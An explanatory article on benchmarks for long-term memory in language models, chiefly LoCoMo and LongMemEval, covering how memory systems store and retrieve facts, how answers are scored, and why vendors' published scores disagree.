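# Benchmarks for long-term memory in language models, and what their average scores hide

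## What is long-term memory in a language model, and how is it tested?

Long-term memory in a language model is the ability to use information from one conversation in a later one. Someone who tells an assistant in March that they are vegetarian expects vegetarian recipes in June. The benchmarks LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both from 2024, measure this with questions about long conversation histories. MemoryArena, from 2026, uses tasks that depend on earlier tasks. Developers usually report the results as one average, and much of what that average measures is the performance of ordinary software around the language model.

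### Why the model alone remembers nothing

What a model learned in training is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that do not change during conversation. The model reads the text of a request, produces a reply and keeps nothing. Anthropic's developer page *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default and tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request. So even within one chat, the assistant can refer to an earlier remark only because the software sends that remark again. OpenAI describes its own text generation requests in the same way. Its developers can continue a conversation by passing the ID of the previous response, which looks like memory, but OpenAI still bills every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) in the chain as input.

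A model's context window is the amount of text it can read at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory and counts the reply being written as part of it. Most current Claude models have a window of a million tokens. A session is one conversation, and a new session starts with nothing from earlier ones in the window. Any information from earlier sessions has to be supplied from outside. The software that decides what to store from past sessions and what to show the model later is called a memory system. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that some researchers have tried building memory into the network itself, but the systems it tests keep memory outside.

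### One fact on its way through

Suppose a user mentions in March, while asking about breakfast, that they take 10 mg of a blood-pressure drug every morning. In June they say the doctor has raised it to 20 mg. In September they open a new session and ask what dose they are on.

The write stage comes during or after each session. The system might store the March conversation whole, split it into rounds (one user message and the reply to it), or have a model summarize it as "takes 10 mg each morning". It has to choose before anyone has asked about the dose, a constraint that *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the benchmark AgingBench, calls the write-before-query barrier. A dose mentioned in passing is easy to leave out. When Wu and colleagues tested the commercial assistant Coze in August 2024, it often failed to record facts that users had given only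 indirectly. A product may also leave the dose out on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory skips health topics unless the user switches them on, though a search of past chats might still find the dose. In June the system must also choose whether to overwrite the March entry or add a second one.

At the retrieval stage, in September, the system searches its store for entries relevant to the question. Both doses match about equally well, and a plain similarity search doesn't consider which came later. To account for time, Wu and colleagues indexed entries by the dates of the events in them and had a model work out a date range from the question. When the store held rounds and a strong model worked out the range, recall (the share of the needed items that the search found) rose by 11.3% on average for questions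 about time.

Next, in the use stage, the model reads what the search returned and replies. If the results include both doses, it has to pick the June one. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the sessions that held the evidence, which ruled out search errors, accuracy still varied by up to 10 points depending on how they laid out the material and prompted the model to read it.

A wrong "10 mg" could therefore come from any stage. Zhu and colleagues sort such failures into four mechanisms: writing dropped the fact, similar entries crowded it out, an old version remained after a change, or an operation such as replacing a model removed it. To find the stage at fault, they use an oracle test, which reruns the question with a perfect substitute for part of the system. *Agent Memory* (2026) divides the path more finely, into seven steps, the last of which is maintenance, or upkeep of the store.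 Many current systems do little or no maintenance, so old entries pile up.

### The main designs

Four designs cover most of what the benchmarks compare. They differ mainly in how much a model does at the write stage.

| Design | Write | Retrieval | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context baseline | Keep the whole transcript | None | Model reads everything |
| Raw-passage retrieval | Cut the transcript into pieces and index them | Search returns the best few | Model reads those pieces |
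| Rewritten summary | A model updates one summary | None, since the summary is always in the prompt | Model reads the summary |
| Extracted entries | A model turns sessions into short facts or notes | Search returns the best few | Model reads those entries |

The full-context baseline is a good yardstick because it has no memory system. The dose can't be lost in writing or missed in a search, though the model can still overlook it. In 2024, Wu and colleagues found that on histories of about 115,000 tokens, GPT-4o answered 60.6% of questions correctly from the full history and 87.0% from the relevant sessions alone. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues found that a strong model given a full history of roughly that length answered nearly all of their direct questions, so the problem may be fading for simple lookups at this size. Anthropic still warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the text grows.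 The baseline also can't be used when the full history exceeds the model's context window. LongMemEval's longer setting runs to about 1.5 million tokens, which is too long for a million-token window.

Retrieving raw passages is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A common version, which *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) uses for comparison, splits the dialogue into chunks of 4,096 tokens and selects those closest in meaning to the question. Nothing is lost when the dialogue is stored, but the search can miss relevant passages. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) notes that giving the model the full context removes retrieval errors but strains its attention, while RAG shows it only the top few passages. The best number of passages depends on the model reading them. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model) got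 sharply worse beyond 3,000 retrieved tokens, whereas GPT-4o was still improving past 20,000.

A rewritten summary avoids the search because it is short enough to include in every prompt, but each rewrite can drop a few rare details. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey, calls this summarization drift. It gives a thought experiment in which a coding agent is told on its first day never to call the production database directly, and the instruction is gone a week and three summaries later. Repeated summaries could similarly turn "takes 20 mg each morning" into "takes blood-pressure medication".

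Systems such as Mem0 and A-Mem combine short extracted notes with a search over them. Wu and colleagues found that replacing the raw rounds with extracted facts lowered accuracy overall because details were lost, but it consistently helped on questions that needed information from several sessions. They guess it helped because extraction put the same kind of fact in the same form across sessions.

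Commercial assistants mix these designs. Claude searches past chats by RAG and also saves entries by topic. An older version, which Anthropic still documents for some business customers, rewrites a summary every 24 hours. ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of saved memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says these tend to go stale, and describes a background process that now builds memory from past chats and revises it. Once July is over, the process puts "You're going to Singapore in July" in the past tense, which is the same kind of revision the medication dose needs.

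### Which model is doing the remembering?

In the last two rows of the table, language models have two roles. The internal model writes and reorganises the store, and the answering model reads what the memory supplies and replies. They can be the same model but don't have to be.

The distinction between storing and reading affects how to interpret a score. Wu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B extract the facts that went into the index, then gave the same ten retrieved items to different answering models. GPT-4o scored 72.0%, Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.2% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.2%. Because the items were the same, the 15-point gap between first and last reflects how well the models read them, not how well the memory was stored. To compare memory systems, a test can instead vary the system and keep the answering model fixed. *Cognis* (2026), a paper on a memory system of that name, does this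 on LongMemEval, with GPT-4.1 answering throughout.

Tests often don't separate how well a model writes notes from how well it uses them. In the main experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the internal model does both, and only one experiment changes the model that writes the notes while keeping the same model to read them. In a trial of commercial assistants by Wu and colleagues, ChatGPT scored 57.7% running on GPT-4o and 71.1% running on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The trial had only 97 questions, and the testers worked by hand through the web interface, so we can't tell from the scores whether the smaller model kept better notes or made better use of them. A leaderboard ranking models by memory may reflect either ability.

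### From history to score

LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues, has the usual form. Each item contains a list of dated sessions, a question, the question's date, and a reference answer (or a description of a good answer, where many replies would do). *Cognis* describes five steps for running the test. The tester loads the sessions into the memory system, waits for it to process them, searches it with the question, has the answering model reply using the search results, and marks the reply.

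Marking is harder than it looks. The older method counts shared words. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, the paper behind LoCoMo, mark answers this way, with a measure called F1. If $P$ is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply, then

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

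The reference answer to the September question is "20 mg". The reply "You now take 20 mg each morning" has seven words, two of them in the reference, so $P = 2/7$, $R = 1$ and F1 is 0.44. The wrong reply "10 mg" shares one of its two words with the reference, so $P$ and $R$ are both 1/2 and F1 is 0.50, higher than for the correct dose. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a system was asked how many doctor's appointments the user had in March. It correctly replied that there were two and described both doctors, but scored 7.7 out of 100 because the reference was only "2".

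Memory benchmarks often use a judge model, a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the reply and decides whether the reply is right. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o, which agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. But the instructions given to judges differ between papers. *Cognis* tells its judge to accept an answer that is off by one when the question is about time. *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* (2026) has its judge give 0 to 3 points on LoCoMo, with 2 for a partly correct answer that a yes-or-no judge might fail.

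The choice of judge also affects the results. *Where to Look and What to Use* graded seven systems on LongMemEval with four judges. The same system came first every time, scoring between 66.8% and 70.0%, but the order below it was less stable. Mem0 narrowly beat MemoryTree when GPT-4o was the judge and lost to it under the other three. Zhu and colleagues avoid judges by asking for a specific value and checking the answer by rule, which works only for questions that have such a value.

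The last step turns hundreds of marks into one number, the aggregate score, and there are two common ways to do it. A micro average gives every question equal weight. *MGRetrieval* (2026) computes its LoCoMo score like this, as the mean F1 over all questions. A macro average first works out a score for each category of question and then averages the categories, so a small category counts as much as a large one. With $N$ questions, $C$ categories, $N_c$ questions in category $c$ and a mark $s_i$ for question $i$:

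$$\text{micro} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i \in c} s_i.$$

An invented system with 100 questions to answer shows the difference:

| Kind of question | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the user stated once | 72 of 80 | 90% |
| Facts the user later changed | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| All questions | 78 of 100 | 78% micro, 60% macro |

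Both averages are correct, but the user whose dose went up in June could not learn from either one that this system is wrong seven times out of ten on questions like theirs.

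## What do LoCoMo and LongMemEval measure?

LoCoMo and LongMemEval both consist of old conversations and questions about them. In LoCoMo, two friends chat with each other, and the system under test reads their conversation as an outsider. In LongMemEval, a user talks to an assistant, and the system answers in the assistant's place. LongMemEval also has a category for facts that change, which LoCoMo lacks. For example, a user's dose might go up in June, and the user might ask about it in September.

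### How LoCoMo's conversations came about

Language models wrote LoCoMo's conversations and people corrected them. Maharana and colleagues gave each of two model-driven speakers a persona (a short character description from an older dialogue dataset, Multi-Session Chat) and a timeline of events in that character's life over several months, with some events causing later ones. The speakers then talked in a series of dated sessions. Before each session, each speaker's model received a summary of the earlier conversations and the events in its character's life since the last one, so that a new job or a trip came up at the right time. The speakers could also send each other photos, which the data file describes in captions. Human annotators then looked for contradictions across the months, edited about 15% of the turns, and removed or replaced about 19% of the images.

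The first version of LoCoMo had 50 conversations and 7,512 questions, according to Wu and colleagues. Maharana and colleagues later cut it to ten of the longest conversations, with 1,986 questions, to make testing paid models cheaper. *RecMem* (2026) reports that these ten average about 16,000 tokens each, and HiMGA's guide to the data file, *LoCoMo 数据集说明* (2026), gives an average of more than 25 sessions and 500 messages. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) still describes 50 conversations, with roughly 200 questions each, but only the smaller version has that many questions per conversation.

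LoCoMo has only ten conversations, so its 1,986 questions are much less independent than the total suggests. If a memory system garbles one conversation while storing it, its answers to about 200 questions suffer. Each conversation is also only 16,000 tokens, less than 2% of a million-token context window, so any leading model can read it in full. A high LoCoMo score therefore doesn't show that a system can cope with a history too long to fit in the context window.

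### The five kinds of LoCoMo question

The examples below all come from one conversation, between characters called Caroline and Melanie. The counts are those of the released file.

| Category | Questions | Example | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | What did the charity race raise awareness for? | Mental health |
| Temporal | 321 | When did Caroline go to the LGBTQ support group? | 7 May 2023 |
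| Multi-hop | 282 | What activities does Melanie partake in? | Pottery, camping, painting, swimming |
| Open-domain | 96 | Would Caroline likely have Dr. Seuss books on her bookshelf? | Yes, since she collects classic children's books |
| Adversarial | 446 | What did Caroline realize after her charity race? | None, because Melanie ran the race |

One remark is enough to answer a single-hop question, but the system must have stored it and be able to retrieve it. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) describes the evidence for these questions as a localized fact, event, preference or detail.

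Answering the temporal example requires working out a date that Caroline never gives. In a session dated 8 May, she mentions that she went "yesterday". A system that stores "Caroline went to a support group yesterday" without the session's date can't answer the question, however good its search is. Other temporal questions are about the order of events.

Melanie's four activities come up in separate remarks across several sessions. A search that returns only the best match finds one of the four, so the system has to retrieve several remarks and combine them.

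Open-domain questions require knowledge from outside the conversation, in this case that Dr. Seuss wrote classic children's books. Answers that depend on this kind of inference can be disputed. *Mnemosyne* (2025), which presents a memory system of the same name, disputes the reference answer to "What might John's degree be in?", which lists political science and two related subjects. The system answered mechanical engineering and gave what its developers consider a clear argument for it.

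In the adversarial example, Melanie ran the race and learned from it that self-care is important, but the question is about Caroline. The correct reply is that the conversation doesn't contain this information. A system that matches on words will find the race and attribute it to Caroline.

EvalScope's *LoCoMo* documents a testing tool that follows the original rules. The tool checks for refusal on adversarial questions and scores the rest with F1, a measure of word overlap.

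### Why 1,540 questions instead of 1,986

Many papers on memory systems leave out the adversarial questions and score only the remaining 1,540, which *RecMem* calls standard protocol. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* argues that most of the systems it compares don't support adversarial questions, and that they test whether a system can spot an unanswerable question rather than how well it remembers. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) leaves them out because they lack reference answers, and *ATANT v1.1* (2026) reports that 444 of the 446 have an empty answer field.

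The missing answers are a weak reason, since the original refusal check doesn't need them. The cost of dropping the category is also larger than it looks. Every one of the remaining 1,540 questions has an answer, so a system that makes something up whenever its search comes back empty pays no penalty for it. For an assistant that answers questions about someone's medication, that would be one of the worst habits to have. Dropping the category also makes the test easier in another way. Single-hop questions rise from 42% of the total to 55%, so more than half of a micro average over the 1,540 comes from looking up single facts. (The answer key for these questions has its own problems: penfieldlabs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, counted 99 errors in it.)

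Scores for individual categories also need care, because later papers often mislabel them. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* traces the confusion to the data file, which numbers the categories from 1 to 5 in a different order from the paper. Single-hop comes first in the paper but is number 4 in the file, where number 1 is multi-hop. Anyone who assumes the orders match will report the 841 single-hop questions, the simplest kind, as open-domain. *ATANT v1.1* calls the same 841 questions "narrative comprehension". *SGMem* (2025) gives LoCoMo 156 single-hop, 133 multi-hop, 133 temporal and 78 open-domain questions. These add up to 500 and match LongMemEval's counts when its three single-session types are combined. Readers can recognize LoCoMo's single-hop category by its 841 questions, whatever label a paper gives it.

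Question answering is one of LoCoMo's three tasks. In event summarization, a model describes what happened to each speaker over a period, and the timelines used to generate the conversations serve as the answer key. In multimodal dialogue generation, it writes a speaker's next message, including any pictures. Papers on memory systems usually report only the question-answering results.

LoCoMo's original results are now out of date. In 2024 Maharana and colleagues found that models fell short of human performance on the benchmark's questions by 56% overall and by 73% on the temporal ones, even with retrieval or a longer context window.

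### How LongMemEval hides its evidence

Wu and colleagues criticized LoCoMo and earlier tests for two reasons. Many used only conversations between people, and others left out sessions in which a user asks an assistant to complete a task, though these are a significant part of how people use assistants and often involve long replies. None tested whether a system remembers what the assistant said or notices that a fact about the user has changed. Their own benchmark, LongMemEval, has 500 questions that test five abilities: extracting information, reasoning across sessions, tracking updates, reasoning about time, and abstaining when the history holds no answer.

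LongMemEval started from the questions and built the conversations around them. For one question, it took "occupation" from a list of 164 attributes of a person's life and had Llama 3 70B write a paragraph about an imaginary user, a marketing specialist who works 40 hours a week and up to 50 in busy periods. Models then proposed about 1,000 questions of each type from paragraphs like this. Human experts found most of them unsatisfactory and kept only about 5%, many after rewriting. The question from the marketing specialist's paragraph was how many hours the user works in a typical week during peak campaign seasons, and the answer is 50.

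The experts next split the answer into two evidence statements, that the user works 40 hours a week on average and that the peak season adds 10. Each statement got its own session, in which one model played the user and another played the assistant. The model playing the user had instructions to bring the fact up indirectly. For instance, the user mentions the extra 10 hours while asking for help with a résumé. Annotators checked every session and edited about 70% of them, mainly to make the wording more natural and to vary where in the session the fact appears.

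The last step was to add unrelated filler sessions around the evidence sessions. In the example, the two evidence sessions are dated 1 May and 3 May, and the question is dated 20 May. A quarter of the filler comes from ShareGPT and a quarter from UltraChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. The other half is simulated sessions about other parts of a user's life. Each question has about 115,000 tokens of history (40 to 50 sessions) in the S version and about 1.5 million tokens (about 500 sessions) in the M version.

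Each LongMemEval question has its own history, so a tester has to fill an empty memory 500 times. On the M version that means processing about 750 million tokens, which may be why many papers report only S. The separate histories have an advantage over LoCoMo's ten shared ones, because a mistake in storing one affects only one question.

LongMemEval's filler sessions are easier to search than a real user's history would be. Wu and colleagues chose sessions that don't conflict with the evidence, since a contradiction could make the reference answer wrong. But a real user might discuss three jobs and a dozen restaurants over a year, which would make the right entry harder to find, so the benchmark probably understates how often similar memories interfere with retrieval. Its dates are also artificial. When the evidence has no fixed date, every session gets a random date in May 2023, which works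 out to about 16 sessions a day in the M version.

### The six types, with a question from each

| Type | Questions | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session-user | 70 | How long is my commute to work? | 45 minutes each way |
| Single-session-assistant | 56 | What was the romantic restaurant in Rome you recommended? | Roscioli |
| Single-session-preference | 30 | Which accessories would suit my photography setup? | Suggestions that fit a Sony camera |
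| Multi-session | 133 | How many musical instruments do I currently own? | 4 |
| Knowledge-update | 78 | Where did I go on my most recent family trip? | Paris |
| Temporal-reasoning | 133 | How many months since my last museum visit with a friend? | 5 |

The first three types fall under information extraction. In the commute example, the user mentioned the 45 minutes in passing while talking about audiobooks, so the system has to keep a detail that was not the subject of the conversation. The assistant suggested the restaurant, so a system that stores only facts about the user has nothing to retrieve. In August 2024, neither ChatGPT nor Coze remembered anything the assistant had said, so Wu and colleagues skipped these questions when they tested the two products. For the photography question, the system has to notice that the user's Sony camera matters and recommend accordingly, rather than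 state a fact. The judge model can pass a reply that doesn't cover every point in the description of a good answer.

To count the user's instruments, a system needs to find four separate remarks, one each about a digital piano, an electric guitar, an acoustic guitar and a drum set. If the search misses one, the total is wrong. A system could also wrongly leave out the drum set, which the user is thinking of selling but still owns. Most LongMemEval questions require information from more than one session, and some from as many as six.

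The family trip is a revision problem like the medication dose. The user mentions a trip to Hawaii last month in one session and a trip to Paris last week in another. Both trips happened, and the system has to work out which is more recent. For this type of question, the judge is instructed to accept a reply that includes the old information as long as it also gives the new answer the question calls for. "You went to Hawaii, and more recently to Paris" would pass. That rule is sensible for a conversation, but a program that reads a single value from memory would need a stricter one.

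To answer the museum question, a system has to find three museum visits, pick the one with a friend, and count from its date (22 January) to the date of the question (25 June). The user mentions the friend, but the date is in the session's timestamp, so a system that stores only one of the two will fail.

The fifth ability, abstention, has no question type of its own. Wu and colleagues took 30 questions from the six types and gave them a false premise. For example, a user who has mentioned a 10-gallon and a 20-gallon fish tank asks how many fish are in the 30-gallon tank, and the system should reply that the user never mentioned a tank of that size. The six types' total of 500 questions includes these 30, which Wu and colleagues mark only with a suffix on the question ID. A paper that reports abstention as a seventh category has therefore either removed the 30 questions from the other types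 or counted them twice. Retrieval scores exclude these questions because no passage in the history contains the answer.

LongMemEval's average depends on how many of its 500 questions fall into each category. Multi-session and temporal questions make up 53%, and knowledge updates 16%. Preference questions make up only 6%, so a system that failed all of them could still score 94%. A buyer looking at the total would hardly notice, even though remembering preferences is central to a personal assistant.

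### What the first tests found in 2024

Wu and colleagues also released a third version of the data that contains only the evidence sessions. Set beside the scores on the full S histories, the scores on it show how much each model lost by having to pick the evidence out of a long text:

| Model | Evidence sessions only | Full history (S) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 33.4% |
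| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 45.4% |
| Phi-3 14B | 70.2% | 38.0% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini 4B | 66.0% | 34.2% |

Wu and colleagues summarize this as a drop of 30% to 60%, a range that also covers a second set of runs in which the model took notes before answering. The percentages are relative to the original score, so GPT-4o's 30% drop was a loss of 26 points. Llama 3.1 70B did better than the 8B version on the evidence alone but worse on the full history, so the larger model's advantage in answering didn't extend to finding information in a long text.

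Retrieval improved scores considerably. On M, whose histories are about 13 times as long as those in S, GPT-4o with the best retrieval set-up reached 72.0%, more than it scored by reading the full histories in S. Small models gained the most. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered 0.8% of the S questions from the full history and 46.6% with a search over stored rounds. Tests by Zhu and colleagues suggest that strong current models no longer need retrieval for simple lookups in histories as long as those in S.

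The trial of commercial assistants, with short histories of three to six sessions, also has results by ability. Wu and colleagues give them as shares, and the number of right answers follows from those:

| Assistant and model | One session (of 16) | Several sessions (of 34) | Updates (of 24) | Time (of 23) | Total (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 22 | 16 | 15 | 69 |
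| ChatGPT, GPT-4o | 11 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 56 |
| Coze, GPT-4o | 13 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 32 |
| Coze, GPT-3.5 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 24 |

ChatGPT did better with GPT-4o-mini than with GPT-4o on every type of question except updates, where the GPT-4o version got four more right. Coze's weaker version was also ahead on updates. Groups of 24 questions are too small to support strong conclusions, and both products have changed since. The testers' notes on the errors are more informative. Coze mostly failed to record a fact in the first place. ChatGPT generally recorded facts at once, but often altered them later when it compressed its notes. These faults need different remedies, but the totals of 69, 56, 32 and 24 don't distinguish them.

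### Revised versions and a successor

In September 2025 Wu and colleagues released a cleaned version of LongMemEval's histories, removing session material that could interfere with whether an answer was correct. The official download now points to this version. Scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable, and results reported only as "LongMemEval-S" may come from either version. Unofficial versions also exist, such as *Cleaned Version of LongMemEval* on Hugging Face, which pairs separately cleaned full histories of about 110,000 tokens with versions of a few hundred tokens.

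*LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests whether a memory system can turn records of an AI agent's work on websites into the knowledge an experienced colleague would have. Its 451 questions cover fixed facts about the environment, facts that change, the steps of a workflow, recurring pitfalls and questions with a false premise. Each history contains 100 to 498 task records and 25 million to 115 million tokens, so even the shortest is far too long for the full-context baseline. A score on this version can't replace a score on the first, because a system that handles website logs well may still fail to recall a user's dose.

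### What MemoryAgentBench and BEAM add

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, ICLR 2026) presents MemoryAgentBench. The benchmark cuts long texts into pieces and feeds them to the system one at a time, as if in a conversation, so the system has to build its memory as it goes. It tests ordinary retrieval and understanding of long texts. Unlike LoCoMo and LongMemEval, it also tests learning a new task from examples seen earlier in the history, and what the paper calls selective forgetting.

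The forgetting test is a harder form of LongMemEval's knowledge updates. The system reads a long numbered list of facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones, and it must answer from the latest. Many of the new facts are false in the real world, so a model that relies on its training will get them wrong. An even harder version requires combining facts. For example, if one entry changes who founded a company and another changes where that person was born, answering a question about the founder's birthplace requires both changes. In the original tests, scores on these combined questions over long histories stayed in single digits. LongMemEval's update questions usually involve one fact that changed once, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a system can handle a user whose circumstances change often.

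BEAM mainly adds length. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) introduces it with 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens each, and 2,000 questions in all. LongMemEval reaches its length by adding unrelated sessions, whereas each BEAM history is one coherent conversation. Relevant and irrelevant passages are therefore more likely to resemble each other, which makes the search harder. BEAM also has questions about the order in which topics came up, about instructions the user gave much earlier, and about contradictions between the user's statements, which the system should point out instead of choosing a side.

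The same paper proposes LIGHT, a memory system that keeps a searchable index of the whole conversation, the most recent turns, and a scratchpad that it updates as the conversation goes on. At the lower end of BEAM's range, testers can compare such a system with a model that reads the whole conversation. At 10 million tokens, a model with a million-token window can read at most a tenth of the history, so the memory system has to select what the model reads.

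## How far can published LoCoMo and LongMemEval scores be trusted?

Published scores can show whether a memory system works at all, but not which of the leading products is best. By late 2026, two vendors, Mem0 and ByteRover, had reported more than 90% on both benchmarks. Other companies had published figures for Mem0 that were lower than its own by 26 points on LoCoMo and 45 points on LongMemEval.

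### The scores and who reports them

Mem0, which sells a memory system, published *AI Memory Benchmarks* (2026, updated in September), a collection of scores that vendors report for their own products. The table below adds two systems. The scores for Memanto come from *Memanto* (2026) by Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues, who built the system, and the score for Hindsight comes from *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked* by Vectorize, which promotes Hindsight.

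| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroMemory | 96.1% | – |
| Zep | 94.7% | 71.2% |
| Mem0 | 92.5% | 94.4% |
| ByteRover | 92.2% or 96.1% | 92.8% |
| Dakera | 88.2% | – |
| Memanto | 87.1% | 89.8% |
| Hindsight | – | 91.4% |

All of these scores come from companies or teams with a stake in the result, although at least one academic comparison also reports 71.2% for Zep. ByteRover has published both of its LoCoMo scores in different places.

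Vendors report much lower scores for each other's products than for their own. ByteRover's comparison has Zep at 75.1% on LoCoMo and Mem0 at 66.9%. On LongMemEval, Vectorize lists Zep at 63.8% and Mem0 at 49.0%. Mem0 attributes the 66.9% to an older version of its algorithm, which may well be right, but Zep and Mem0, the two best-known vendors, were already disputing each other's results in 2025. Penfield's *Milla Jovovich just released an AI memory system* recounts that Zep accused Mem0 of testing a misconfigured copy of Zep. Mem0's chief technology officer replied that Zep's claimed 84% on LoCoMo was really 58.44%.

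### Why the same benchmark gives different scores

LoCoMo and LongMemEval fix the conversations and questions, but the tester chooses the answering model, its prompt, how much text the memory system may supply and, in practice, the judge model. In the 2024 tests on LongMemEval, changing only the answering model moved the score by 15 points, with the same retrieved items.

Published scores come from different set-ups. In Memori Labs' *LoCoMo Benchmark Experiments*, GPT-4.1-mini both writes the answers and marks them. Dakera leaves out reranking, a step in which a language model re-sorts the search results before the answering model sees them. Mem0 thinks this choice explains much of the gap between Dakera's score and its own. Abtahi and colleagues adjusted the retrieval limit, the prompt and the answering model in stages to reach Memanto's final scores, so those scores reflect these changes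 as well as the memory system.

Published scores can also cover different questions. AutoMem, another vendor, reports 89.27% on 233 questions from two of LoCoMo's ten conversations, a subset its developers use for quick checks. They dropped an earlier score of 100% on the adversarial questions and now call that score fake. They use GPT-4o as the judge, under a model name that OpenAI can point to a newer version at any time, so the same answers could get different marks later.

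In *Proposal*, Penfield suggests a standard track in which every system uses the same answering model and prompt, with results from other set-ups listed separately. That would remove the biggest source of confusion, but it would not show how well a product works with the model its customers use.

The amount of retrieved text matters as much as the model. In *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026) compared eight systems, including their own, Theoria, on 66 questions about 81 research papers. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers for most of the systems. Graphiti, the graph software behind Zep, scored highest, at 8.04 out of 10, but it supplied about 2.6 million characters of text per question, roughly 125 times as much as plain passage retrieval.

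Sheverev and colleagues then set a target of 30,000 characters and switched off the option that returned whole papers. Graphiti fell to 5.27, while plain retrieval scored 7.25 and Theoria 7.19. Because they changed both settings, the drop can't be attributed to length alone. But it shows that Graphiti's lead came from the original text, which its graph of extracted facts couldn't replace.

### A perfect score without remembering

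In April 2026 a new open-source system called MemPalace launched with claims of 100% on both benchmarks. Penfield read the test code and found that the LongMemEval test only ran a search for each question and never produced an answer. It counted a success if any session containing evidence appeared in the top five results. A question that needs four sessions, such as the one about the user's musical instruments, would pass if the search returned only one of them.

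Its LoCoMo test retrieved up to 50 sessions per question, but each conversation has only 19 to 32, so the search returned every session and Claude Sonnet picked out the right one. When the search returned ten sessions and no model helped choose, the right session was among them 60.3% of the time.

MemPalace's perfect LongMemEval score also depended on tuning to the test questions. Its developers looked at the last three questions the system got wrong, wrote a fix for each and ran the same 500 questions again. Vectorize reports that the system scored 98.4% on questions not used for tuning, which is still a retrieval score. Most of these problems were disclosed in the project's own notes but not in the launch post.

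### Changing what counts as found changes the winner

Retrieval scores also depend on whether an entry extracted from the evidence counts as the evidence, which papers rarely state. For example, a system might store a user's remark about a 10 mg dose word for word, together with an extracted entry, "takes 10 mg each morning". The benchmark marks the original remark as the evidence, so a search that returns only the extracted entry could be scored as a hit or a miss.

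In *Same Ranking, Different Winner*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) measured how much scores depend on which search results get credit. They saved the top 60 results of each search on LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S and scored them under three rules. One credits only the original remark, one credits anything the system made or kept from that remark, and one credits only rewritten entries. They used nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the credited entries get closer to the top. Switching between the original-only and rewritten-only rules changed nDCG on 83.4% to 94.0% of the questions that both rules could score.

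Their tests of Mem0 and MemoryOS, two published memory systems, show the effect on a ranking:

| What counts as correct | Mem0 | MemoryOS |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo: original remark only | 0.275 | **0.434** |
| LoCoMo: anything from that remark | **0.663** | 0.579 |
| LoCoMo: rewritten entries only | **0.617** | 0.409 |
| LongMemEval-S: original remark only | **0.567** | 0.231 |
| LongMemEval-S: anything from that remark | 0.717 | **0.812** |
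| LongMemEval-S: rewritten entries only | 0.435 | **0.730** |

On LoCoMo, Mem0 loses under the original-only rule and wins under the other two. On LongMemEval-S, the results are reversed. Neither system's behavior changed between rows for the same benchmark.

The scoring rule can also change how many facts a developer decides to store per remark. Panthi and Abdelfattah built stores that kept at most one, five or eight extracted facts per remark and tested them on 453 questions. With keyword search, the one-fact store beat the five-fact store under the original-only and rewritten-only rules, but the five-fact store won under the rule that credits anything from the remark.

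The looser rules can't be assumed to be more accurate either, because an entry that came from the right remark may have lost a detail the answer needs, such as a dose. Panthi and Abdelfattah collected all 1,902 cases in which the original remark was missing from the results but both looser rules gave credit. Five language models then judged whether the credited entry supported the answer. By majority vote, they found full support in 29.2% of cases, partial support in 39.6% and none in 31.2%.

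None of the 11 papers checked, including those behind LoCoMo and LongMemEval, specified which stored versions earn credit. This omission directly affects retrieval scores such as MemPalace's. It doesn't affect most vendors' headline figures, which measure the final answer, but developers still use retrieval scores to decide what to store.

### Parts that silently did nothing

A low score for a rival's product may only mean that the tester installed it badly. Sheverev and colleagues ran into three such faults in their own tests, and the software didn't stop with an error when they happened:

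- After they changed the working directory, a link to the stored memories pointed to an empty folder. Most searches then returned no text at all.
- A missing software package switched off keyword search in Mem0 for an entire phase of testing. The only sign was a warning while the papers were loading.
- A local database ran out of memory at 38,330 entries, and the testers found out only when a later search failed.

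Adding keyword search to plain passage retrieval raised the score by 0.50 points out of 10 on a second benchmark, which has 98 questions about Transformer research. This was the largest gain in the study. A tester who missed the warning would have published a lower score for Mem0 and blamed its design. Sheverev and colleagues now recommend testing each system on a question with a known answer before starting a run, and confirming that changing the retrieval limit changes how much text comes back.

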